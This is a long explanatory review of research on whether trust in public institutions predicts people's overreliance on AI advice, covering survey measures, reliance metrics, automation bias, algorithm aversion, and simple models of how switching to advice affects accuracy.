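# Does trust in institutions predict overreliance on AI advice?

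## What institutional trust, reliance and overreliance mean and how they are measured

Overreliance on AI advice means following wrong advice when one's own judgment, or information within reach, would have given a better answer. Institutional trust is a person's confidence that public bodies such as the government, the civil service, the courts or public science will act competently and fairly. The two could be linked because someone who trusts a public body has a reason to accept the answers it gives, including answers that an AI system produced.

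Suppose a benefits agency has a chatbot on its website. Anna, who trusts the agency, and Ben, who does not, both receive a housing supplement and have just started part-time jobs. They each ask the chatbot whether they must report the job, and it incorrectly answers no. They must report it within two weeks, and each has a letter at home from the agency that states this rule.

Anna's trust in the agency could make her more or less likely to follow the wrong answer. She may accept it because she trusts the agency, or she may trust the agency enough to keep and read its letters, and so find the correct rule. Ben, who may think little of the agency, may catch the error, but he may also act on the answer because the telephone line is closed and he has nothing else to go on. Finding out whether trust predicts overreliance therefore requires measuring what people believe separately from what they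 do.

### Attitudes and behaviour

Anna's confidence in the agency differs from social trust, which is the belief that most people are trustworthy. Someone can trust strangers but distrust the tax office. Her confidence also differs from trust in AI, which is an attitude towards AI in general or towards one system. Researchers usually measure trust in AI with survey questions. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a standard definition of trust for research on how people work with machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

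Reliance means acting on a system's advice, whatever one says about trusting it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, likewise distinguish trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, the act of following that party's advice.

Some papers use these terms differently. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats scores on a trust questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance". A finding that a group "trusts AI more" can therefore be based on questionnaire answers or on what people did with advice, so readers have to check the method to know which.

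The difference between attitude and behaviour matters because the two are not closely related. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found them "quite low" on average.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a study from a US Army laboratory, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators complete four trials of a simulated flying exercise. The aviators handled several tasks at once and could choose to automate each one. Neither their general propensity to trust technology nor their stated trust in the system predicted how they used the automation. They were more likely to automate fast-changing subtasks, and they followed the automation's prompts more often when their mental workload was high.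 Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, so the evidence that workload matters is stronger than the evidence that trust does not.

Larger samples do show a weak link. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people with higher trust scores were more likely to follow the AI's advice. The correlation between those scores and how often people used the AI's explanation to decide was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. People who checked the underlying evidence tended to have lower trust scores, and one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If that is typical, distrust protects people mainly by making them check, and it will protect them much less where checking is hard.

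*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI and found that only trust in its competence predicted reliance, and did so modestly. This makes institutional trust harder to use as a predictor, because confidence in a public body combines a belief in its competence with a belief in its fairness. Anna, for example, may think the agency is very fair but that its software is very poor.

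Some students are in a similar position to Ben. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained about AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics but relied on it anyway. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The interviews cannot show how common this is, but they give a plausible reason for the low correlations. People decide whether to trust a source by judging its quality, but whether they rely on it also depends on what else is available and how awkward it is to ask.

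### How surveys measure institutional trust

The most detailed recent figures come from a trust survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Respondents rate their trust in the national government from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD counts 0 to 4 as low or no trust, 5 as neutral, and 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust. In the 2025 round, across 33 member countries, 40% had high or moderately high trust, 43% had low or no trust, and 15% were neutral.

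These are averages of country averages, so Iceland counts for as much as Germany. In most countries, polling firms drew respondents from online panels, using quotas to make the sample resemble the adult population. Quota sampling is common but weaker than random sampling.

The answer depends heavily on which institution the question names:

| Institution | High or moderately high trust, 2025 |
|---|---|
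| National government | 40% |
| National civil service | 45% |
| Local government | 46% |
| Courts and judicial system | 54% |
| Police | 63% |
| Armed forces | 66% |

A study that sorts people or countries into "high trust" and "low trust" can get different groups depending on which institution people are asked about. In France, trust in local government is 30 percentage points higher than trust in the national government. Denmark is not among the eight countries where a majority trusts the national government, yet 77% of Danes trust the courts. For the benefits chatbot, the question about the civil service fits best. The OECD finds that people's experience of public services affects their trust in the civil service much more than it affects their trust in the national government, which follows their views of how the government handles large and complex decisions.

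Trust in the national government is also the more volatile measure. In Japan, the share of people with high or moderately high trust rose by 22 percentage points between 2021 and 2025. Some of this trust is partisan, so the OECD's statistical models control for whether respondents voted for a party in power. They also control for interpersonal trust. Any study that links institutional trust to AI needs to do the same, or it may attribute to institutional trust an effect of people's general tendency to trust.

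Other surveys word the question differently. In the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll, respondents say whether they "tend to trust" or "tend not to trust" an institution. Someone who would have picked 5 on the OECD's scale must choose one of these answers or decline to answer, so percentages from the two surveys are not directly comparable.

### How experiments measure reliance

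To observe reliance, researchers usually have a person answer a question alone, then show the advice, then let the person answer again. Whatever changes between the two answers is a sign of the advice's influence. When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ben first guesses that his supplement will be 100 euros a month, the chatbot's figure is 200, and he settles on 150. He has moved 50 of a possible 100 euros, so his weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that he ignored the advice, and 1 means that he adopted it fully. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that a person who gets advice from one randomly chosen peer should generally split the difference, a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30% to 35% of the way.

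The formula does not include the correct answer. If Ben is really entitled to 190 euros, moving from 100 to 150 reduces his error from 90 to 40. If he is entitled to 110, the same move increases his error from 10 to 40. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases. A high average weight among trusting people would therefore show that they follow advice more, but not whether they follow it too much.

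For questions with a right and a wrong answer, the appropriate measure is the switch rate, which is the share of cases in which a person who disagreed with the advice changes to it. Like the previous measure, it doesn't distinguish overreliance from appropriate reliance unless researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong advice. In a hypothetical example, Anna and Ben each answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about benefit rules, and each disagrees with the chatbot 100 times. For each of them, the chatbot is right in 60 of those disagreements and wrong in the other 40.

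| | Switches to right advice (of 60) | Switches to wrong advice (of 40) | Overall switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 45 (75%) | 5 (12.5%) | 50% |
| Ben | 25 (42%) | 25 (62.5%) | 50% |

Anna and Ben have the same overall switch rate, but Anna mostly told good advice from bad, while Ben gave up correct answers five times as often as she did. Ben also rejected correct advice more often, which is called underreliance. Anna's reliance is better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matches how often the system is right.

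Liking AI, following its advice and overrelying on it need different evidence. Survey answers can show that people with high institutional trust like AI more. A higher overall switch rate or weight of advice among them would show that they follow its advice more, but only their response to wrong advice can show that they overrely on it. They may also follow both right and wrong advice more readily. They would then overrely more and underrely less, and the net effect on their accuracy would depend on how often the system was right.

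Researchers have been slow to agree on measures that make these distinctions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. They excluded those that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, which left 22. The most common measure in these studies was still the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16. Thirteen measured overreliance separately and eight measured underreliance. In 20 of the 22, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, often doing tasks in which they had no stake, which limits how far the results apply to a claimant whose rent depends on the answer.

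Studies also differ in how they score cases where a person and the AI make the same mistake from the start. If Ben already believed that he had nothing to report, and the chatbot's answer agreed, an older scoring method counts his final error as overreliance. A newer method, in use since 2023, leaves such cases out because the advice may have changed nothing. It scores only disagreements, measuring how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. This isolates the effect of advice much better, but it misses the harm done when a system confirms a mistake that the letter on the kitchen table would have corrected.

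Outside the laboratory, people seldom record an answer before they see AI advice. They consult a benefits chatbot, for example, because they do not know the rule. Records from working systems can show that users acted on wrong advice, but they rarely show what those users would have decided on their own.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on overreliance began with cockpits and control rooms, well before chatbots. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on several years of experiments, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it or despite contrary information. Ben makes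 an error of commission if he fails to report his job because of the chatbot's answer. If he had asked a general question about his duties and the answer had left out the reporting rule, his failure to report would have been an error of omission.

In Skitka's main experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them the aid was imperfect and the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed the wrong recommendation an average of 3.92 times, and almost a quarter did so all six times.

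These students underrated the aid, estimating its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. They still followed it against instruments they knew to be accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that overreliance is simply too much trust. A busy screen and a prompt that was easy to obey seem to have been enough to make them follow it. The aid helped overall, as students who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 for those who didn't.

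The pattern appeared in more than one laboratory. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, found that imperfect decision aids lead to errors of both omission and commission. The review also found that complacency, a related drop in attention when people handle several tasks at once, affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

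Other researchers asked whether people accept advice from algorithms at all, and their findings appeared to point the opposite way. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done in their degree. Participants then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own, would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study, but participants who had watched it make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it. In three of the four experiments that tested this, the drop was clear even among those who had seen the model beat the human. Watching a person make larger errors did not reliably reduce confidence in that person.

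"Algorithm aversion" now means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm is the better source. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers have often cited the 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which it did not find. In that paper, participants who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose the human.

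Logg and colleagues reported the opposite effect, algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people. The effect shrank when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

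This experiment, often cited as a sign that the public defers to machines, shows that a label can increase reliance. It could not have detected overreliance, because it contained no bad advice. The man weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect, and the 0.45 weight participants gave it was, if anything, too low.

By 2026 the evidence showed that people distrust algorithms in some situations and defer to them in others. Irlenbusch reviewed economic experiments, mainly from 2020 onwards, and concluded that the response varies with the task, the incentives and who will take the blame. Chevrier and colleagues, for instance, found that participants followed poor advice more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, and earned less as a result. Ivanova-Stenzel found that participants underused both human and AI agents, even those demonstrably better than they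 were, which looks more like a wish to stay in control than a view about machines. Jung and Seiter found that time pressure made people readier to use an algorithm's forecast because it lowered their confidence in their own forecasts. Irlenbusch adds that refusing AI is not always a mistake, since some people object on principle to a machine deciding certain matters.

Reliance varies with the setting, which includes the institution behind the system. Irlenbusch argues that trust in AI is partly a form of institutional trust. People affected by an algorithm seldom see its training data or test results, so they judge it by the organisation that uses it. They also compare it with the human alternative. Pethig and Kroenung found that women were more likely to choose evaluation by an algorithm when the alternative was a male evaluator, largely because they thought the algorithm was more objective.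 For Anna, the agency's name counts in the chatbot's favour. Ben might rely on the chatbot less because he distrusts the agency, or more because it spares him from dealing with the agency's staff.

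## How trust in an institution could change the use of AI advice

Four accounts describe how trust in a public body could affect the use of AI advice. In trust transfer, people who trust the body come to trust its AI system too. In substitution, people who distrust officials turn to AI instead. In warranted trust, people trust the bodies that deserve it, so they are mostly right to follow those bodies' systems. In specific learning, general trust matters only until people know the system itself. More than one account can hold at once. For example, Anna might trust an agency's benefits chatbot because she trusts the agency, while Ben, who distrusts the agency, takes the same question to a commercial chatbot.

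### Trust transfer

Much of the theory of trust transfer comes from research on online shopping. *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) studied how people judge an unfamiliar company when a website they trust links to it. *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) explains trust transfer by the way people perceive groups. When two organisations seem to interact and to resemble each other, people treat them as a unit and apply their judgment of one to the other.

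In Stewart and Zhang's pretest, 114 consumers shopped for a laptop using the websites of a trusted computing magazine and an unknown vendor. Those who saw a link labelled as a partnership thought the two companies interacted more than those who saw a link labelled as an advertisement. People who perceived more interaction trusted the vendor more, and those who trusted it more were more willing to buy. Perceived similarity had no such effect.

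By this reasoning, Anna's trust should help a chatbot on the agency's own site, under its logo, far more than a commercial chatbot that answers questions about benefits. The effect should be largest at the start, because the theory concerns first impressions of unknown parties. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans who trusted the government more were more in favour of regulating AI, so trusting the government does not necessarily mean embracing AI in general.

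In *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, Chen, Kombo and colleagues (2026) review two reasons why transferring trust to a stranger might be sensible. First, a trusted party's willingness to vouch for the stranger is information about the stranger. Second, the trusted party has something to lose. During the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, for example, community representatives went from door to door on the government's behalf, and residents believed them because they would have faced serious social consequences for misleading their neighbours. Anna has both reasons to believe the chatbot if the agency answers for its mistakes, but only the first if the agency disclaims responsibility in the small print.

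### Substitution

Chen and colleagues also ran a randomised test of whether trust transfers between institutions, though without any AI. They told 11,290 people in and around Nairobi about a new portal for county services. Some read that the county government was launching it, some that the telecoms company Safaricom was, and some that the two were launching it together. Participants trusted Safaricom more than the county, but news of the partnership did not raise trust in the county, as it should have if trust transferred. People who read only about Safaricom were more willing to use the portal but trusted the county less, and this pattern seemed to come from those who already distrusted the county.

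The null result on transfer is weak evidence about chatbots. Participants already had views about their county government, whereas the theory concerns unknown parties, and trust would have had to transfer from a company to a government. The substitution result is more relevant because people who distrusted the government preferred a public service when it appeared to come from someone else. However, this result measures only stated willingness, in a sample that was mostly under 35 and 70% male. The Kenyan state is also one of Safaricom's two largest shareholders, so a system may only need to look separate from the government to attract people who distrust the government.

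If people substitute AI for institutions they distrust, those with low institutional trust should rely more on systems that seem independent of officials. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) make a similar argument about China in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*. They think official backing may count against a domestic chatbot among users who distrust institutions, and their survey found that the chatbot's advantage over ChatGPT was weaker in that group.

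Transfer and substitution therefore predict opposite effects of trust, but for different systems. Ben might reject the agency chatbot's wrong answer and accept the same answer from a commercial chatbot. If researchers asked only about "AI", the two effects could cancel out, and trust would appear to have no effect.

### Warranted trust

People's trust in public bodies depends partly on what those bodies do. Chen and colleagues cite experiments and natural experiments in which trust rose after people read about a local government's plans to expand services, after a city improved its parks, and among people living near renovated health centres. If people generally trust competent institutions more, and competent institutions run better AI systems, then people who trust their institutions will follow those systems' advice more often and will usually be right to do so.

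This account explains differences between places better than differences between people in the same place. Anna and Ben deal with the same agency and the same chatbot, so Anna's greater trust does not make the answers she receives more accurate. An agency can also earn people's trust by paying benefits on time and then buy a poor chatbot. Trust that was justified for payments then misleads people about the chatbot.

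### Specific learning

People may rely on their general trust to judge an institution until they know more about it. PytlikZillig, Kimbrough and colleagues (2017), in *A longitudinal and experimental study of the impact of knowledge*, tested this idea on Nebraska's water regulators, which few people know anything about. They expected people to first judge an unfamiliar institution by their general trust, then distinguish it from other institutions as they learned about it, and eventually settle into a stable trust or distrust.

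The 185 participants, students at two universities in the American Midwest, completed six surveys over 15 months. From the second survey on, the researchers randomly assigned some to read about the water regulators and the rest about the state's child welfare department. All participants rated their trust in the water regulators, in government generally and in other people.

The results partly supported the theory. Among students who did not read about the regulators, each extra point of growth in trust in government came with an extra 0.62 points of growth in trust in the regulators. Among those who did read about them, the figure was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero. A second analysis, of how the two kinds of trust moved together from survey to survey, gave results in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant.

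Trust in other people, by contrast, did not clearly lose its influence. Its survey-to-survey correlation with trust in the regulators was about the same in both groups (0.26 and 0.24). The reading may also have been a weak treatment, since it made students feel better informed but their scores on a factual test did not rise significantly faster than the other group's.

Applied to AI, the account predicts that Anna's trust in the agency will shape her first few exchanges with the chatbot, and that her experience with the chatbot will then replace that trust. This can happen only if she finds out whether its answers were right. Users of a weather app see its mistakes within a day, but a claimant may not learn that an answer was wrong until the agency demands its money back.

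Familiarity may also make people slower to change their minds. When students who read about the water regulators changed their view of how trustworthy the regulators were, that change affected their trust less by the end of the study than at the beginning. If AI users behave similarly, someone who has had a year of good answers from a chatbot may be slow to notice when an update makes it worse.

### When following more advice helps

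The accounts make predictions about how often people follow advice, which is a different matter from how often they end up right. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions alone, sees the AI's answer and then decides. The person is initially right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. When the two agree, the person keeps the answer. When they disagree, the person switches in a share s of cases. There are four possibilities:

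| Person at first | AI | Probability | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | ha | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | h(1 − a) | 1 − s |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − h)a | s |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − h)(1 − a) | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives:

final accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − s) + (1 − h)as = h + s(a − h)

Switching more often therefore helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts when it is less accurate. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 70% of questions correctly on their own. Anna trusts the agency more and switches in 80% of disagreements, while Ben switches in 30%. The table shows what happens over 1,000 questions with a good chatbot and a bad one.

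| Chatbot's accuracy | Person | Mistakes corrected | Right answers given up | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Ben | 81 | 21 | 76% |
| 90% | Anna | 216 | 56 | 86% |
| 50% | Ben | 45 | 105 | 64% |
| 50% | Anna | 120 | 280 | 54% |

Anna accepts more wrong advice than Ben from both chatbots, but she finishes ten percentage points ahead of him with the good one and ten points behind with the bad one.

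Whether people would benefit from taking more AI advice depends on the task. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten experimental datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. In one dataset, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so simply taking more of its advice would have helped them. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so following it more often would not have helped unless they also became better at recognising its mistakes.

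### Following right and wrong advice at different rates

The formula so far assumes that people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. Let s1 be the switch rate when the AI is right and s0 the rate when it is wrong. Then:

final accuracy = h + a(1 − h)s1 − (1 − a)h s0

The second term counts the mistakes the AI corrects, and the third counts the right answers the person gives up. Berger and colleagues use an equivalent formula. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports s1 as "relative AI reliance" and 1 − s0 as "relative self-reliance."

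People who rely on AI equally often can still differ greatly in accuracy, as Anna and Ben did in the earlier example. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and a person's final answers match it two-thirds of the time, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from one-third to 100%, as Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) calculate in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

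Trust by itself should raise the rates at which people accept both right and wrong answers. When Anna reads an answer, she cannot see whether it is wrong. If she accepts it because she trusts the institution behind the chatbot, that reason applies equally to right and wrong answers. To tell them apart, she needs evidence about the particular answer, such as her own knowledge or the agency's letter.

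*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) reports that how often doctors accepted wrong AI advice and rejected correct advice varied with their trust in the AI. In the experiment, 20 doctors made 30 diagnoses each with a simulated AI assistant. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The experiment did not assign trust at random, so part of the difference may come from doctors who trusted the assistant and deferred to it because they were unsure of themselves.

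These doctors were rating one assistant from experience, which is much more closely related to the decision to follow its advice than confidence in a public body is. Srinivasan and Thomason note that earlier studies found no link between people's general propensity to trust and their reliance on AI. That is consistent with people learning how much to trust a particular system, and it suggests that any effect of institutional trust will be weaker than the effect of trust in the system.

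Trust could still change the gap between s1 and s0 by changing how much people check. Suppose a person checks a share k of disagreements against a reliable source and follows only the right advice in those cases. In the rest, the person accepts the AI's answer with probability t, which depends on trust. Then:

s1 = k + (1 − k)t

s0 = (1 − k)t

If Anna never checks and t is 0.8, s1 and s0 are both 0.8, and the bad chatbot reduces her accuracy to 54%, as in the table. If her trust in the agency leads her to keep its letters and check half of the disagreements against them, s1 rises to 0.9 and s0 falls to 0.4. Her accuracy with the same chatbot is then 69.5%, almost as high as if she had never used it. If trust instead makes checking seem unnecessary, it lowers k and raises t, and both changes raise s0.

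Overreliance can therefore mean a trait or a loss. The trait is a tendency to accept wrong advice, which is a high s0. The loss is the number of right answers people give up, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong. For example, people in a high-trust country might accept 80% of wrong advice from public chatbots that are right 95% of the time, while people in a low-trust country accept 40% of wrong advice from chatbots that are right only 70% of the time. If people in both countries are right 70% of the time on their own, those in the high-trust country give up 28 right answers per 1,000 questions and those in the low-trust country give up 84, even though people in the high-trust country are twice as likely to accept wrong advice.

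In the experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed, people switched to the AI's answer too rarely. They did so in 34% of the disagreements in which the AI was right and 20% of those in which it was wrong. By these figures, advice raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, because the AI was right in most disagreements. Doubling both rates would double the gain to about 9 points, even though people would accept twice as much wrong advice.

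However, accuracy counts every question equally, even though some errors have worse consequences than others. If advice corrects Anna's answers about office opening hours but leads her to replace correct answers about rent with wrong ones, her score can improve even though she loses money. A high s0 is therefore worth knowing about even where advice helps on average.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

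The formulas assume that a person's errors and the AI's are independent, but some questions are hard for both. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, strongly in forecasting and more modestly in predicting the results of studies. Prompting the models to correct human errors or to reason differently did not reliably change the correlation.

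Let c be the covariance of the two sets of errors, a measure that *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also uses. It is the share of questions that both get wrong, minus the share that would be expected if their errors were independent. If h and a stay the same, a positive c makes both kinds of disagreement rarer by that amount. The AI has fewer of the person's mistakes to correct, and the person has fewer of the AI's mistakes to resist. Final accuracy then changes by:

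−c(s1 − s0)

If a person and an AI make more of their errors on the same questions, but each is right as often as before, final accuracy doesn't change for someone who switches at the same rate whether the advice is right or wrong, because corrections and losses shrink equally. Accuracy falls for people who can tell good advice from bad, since they get fewer chances to use that skill. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and when their answers differ, the person switches to the AI's answer 80% of the time if it is right and 20% if it is wrong. With independent errors, both are wrong on 3% of questions and the person's final accuracy is 90.2%. If both are wrong on 8%, it falls to 87.2%, which is lower than the 90% the person would get by following the AI every time.

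People seem to gain less from AI help when the AI makes the same mistakes they do. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports smaller gains from AI help in a book-review task than in its other tasks, and the AI's errors overlapped more with people's there. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that when a person's and an AI's errors are correlated above a certain level, no method of combining their answers by confidence can beat the better of the two.

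A second opinion also helps less when the person giving it tends to make the same mistakes as the AI. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's advice, settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time, which suggests that the questions the AI got wrong were also hard for people.

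People may not allow for this overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that someone who wrongly treats the AI's information as independent of their own can make worse decisions with the AI than without it. Anna may be more exposed to this than Ben. If she learned the rules from an outdated agency leaflet that the chatbot also draws on, she and the chatbot will agree on the wrong answer, and she will take the agreement as confirmation.

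## Surveys that link institutional trust to trust in AI

People who trust their government or scientists more also tend to trust AI a little more, which fits the idea of trust transfer. Other surveys seem to support substitution instead. In one, students with less trust in the people around them chose AI as a guide more often, and in another, respondents trusted chatbots more than politicians. The researchers asked different questions, so these findings conflict less than they appear to.

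### Japan and the United Kingdom

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, surveyed online panels of 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the UK in November 2024. Respondents rated their trust in AI, the national government, university scientists and other people on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how many extra points of trust in AI went with one extra point of each of the other kinds of trust. The estimates compare people who were alike in the remaining kinds of trust, in characteristics such as age and education, and in several attitudes to AI.

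| One extra point of trust in | Japan | UK |
|---|---|---|
| The government | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| University scientists | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Other people | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Someone who trusts the government completely (7) would be expected to trust AI about 0.7 points more than an otherwise similar person who does not trust the government at all (1). The expected gap between people one standard deviation above and below the average for trust in government is only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

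By these estimates, even someone who trusted the government completely but was otherwise average would give AI a trust rating below the midpoint of 4, at about 3.8 in Japan and 3.0 in the UK. The overall averages were 3.4 and 2.5.

These estimates come from the researchers' fullest models, which include a question about losing one's job to AI and so cover only people in work (1,973 in Japan and 783 in the UK). Without that question, the models cover everyone, and the figures for trust in government are 0.14 in Japan and 0.10 in the UK. In the simplest models, which leave out attitudes to AI, they are 0.15 and 0.16. The fullest models may understate the link because they hold optimism about AI constant. If trusting the government makes people more optimistic about AI, and that optimism makes them trust AI, the estimates leave out this part of the effect.

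In Japan, people who thought AI would replace their job trusted it more, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that people in an ageing country with too few workers may see automation as necessary. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what trusting AI meant, so some may have been rating how capable it is, and people who think AI could do their job would rate it as capable.

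### Questions about institutions and questions about AI

The link looks much stronger when the question about institutions also mentions AI. In 2023, Bullock and colleagues told 1,099 Americans that AI systems have many parts and asked how much they trusted several of these, including governments. The answers correlated at 0.62 with trust in AI technologies. The correlation fell to 0.39 when the researchers averaged this question with two others about the government's power to regulate AI.

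Someone who dislikes AI may give a low rating to anything described as part of it, which would inflate the higher figure. However, the two added questions are about what governments can do, and a person can think a government is powerful without trusting it, which could also have lowered the correlation.

Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, point out a similar problem with a large international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. In that survey's model, an "institutional" factor was the strongest driver of trust in AI, with a coefficient of 0.62. But this factor measures confidence in AI's developers and regulation, and people who think AI is well made and well regulated already have good reasons to trust it. The result therefore does not show that general trust in public bodies has such a strong effect.

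Results are less consistent when the questions about institutions do not mention AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. Respondents said whether AI was good or bad for humanity, which is not quite the same as saying whether they trust it. The researchers sorted the countries into three groups. In two of these, covering 20 countries, people with more confidence in the competence and honesty of institutions viewed AI more favourably than people in the same country whose other values were similar.

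In a separate model that used several hundred survey items, however, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could lead the model to predict a less favourable view of AI. By far the best predictor was the belief that science and technology make the world better. This belief may explain part of the result for scientists in Japan, since people who think well of science have a reason to trust both scientists and AI.

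Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position. The group most favourable to AI, at 62%, had relatively weak confidence in institutions. In a group the researchers call "institution-trusting", 56% were favourable, close to the overall 57%. Within the most favourable group, however, members with more confidence in institutions were more favourable to AI. Comparing groups can therefore give the opposite impression from comparing people within a group.

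### Domestic and foreign chatbots in China

Trust transfer should depend on whether people connect the AI system with the institution they trust. Huang and colleagues tested this between February and April 2025 by asking 405 people in China each about both DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT. They measured cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, and affective trust, which concerns emotional connection and support. All scales ran from 1 to 5. In the table, low and high institutional trust mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

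| | Low institutional trust | High institutional trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust in DeepSeek | 3.20 | 3.68 | 0.48 |
| Affective trust in ChatGPT | 3.11 | 3.25 | 0.14 |
| Cognitive trust in DeepSeek | 3.36 | 3.81 | 0.45 |
| Cognitive trust in ChatGPT | 3.38 | 3.62 | 0.24 |

People with low institutional trust trusted the two chatbots about equally. Those with high institutional trust trusted DeepSeek more, by 0.43 points in affective trust and 0.19 in cognitive trust. By these figures, each extra point of institutional trust widened DeepSeek's lead by about 0.22 points in affective trust and 0.14 in cognitive trust. Both effects were statistically significant, with stronger evidence for the affective one.

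In this survey, DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT grew with trust in institutions and disappeared among people who distrusted them, which supports trust transfer. Those people also trusted ChatGPT less than others did, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of institutions led people to turn to foreign AI instead.

Trust in ChatGPT also rose with institutional trust. Trust transfer does not easily explain this, because the Chinese government restricts access to ChatGPT and does not vouch for it. People with high institutional trust may be more trusting in general, more enthusiastic about AI, or more likely to pick high numbers in surveys. If these tendencies raised trust in both chatbots equally, they would account for about 30% of the difference in affective trust in DeepSeek and about half of the difference in cognitive trust.

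The sample was young and included many students, whose average age was 19. Participants had to have used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product in the previous three months, which excluded anyone who used only Chinese AI, whether because they distrusted foreign systems or could not access them. The institutional trust scale also included statements about how well the government handles AI, so it may exaggerate the link in the same way the American question did.

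### Distrust of other people

In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) argue that people who distrust others turn to AI because it seems more neutral or competent. They gave 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. For each one, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. They chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%, and they preferred AI mainly for factual questions.

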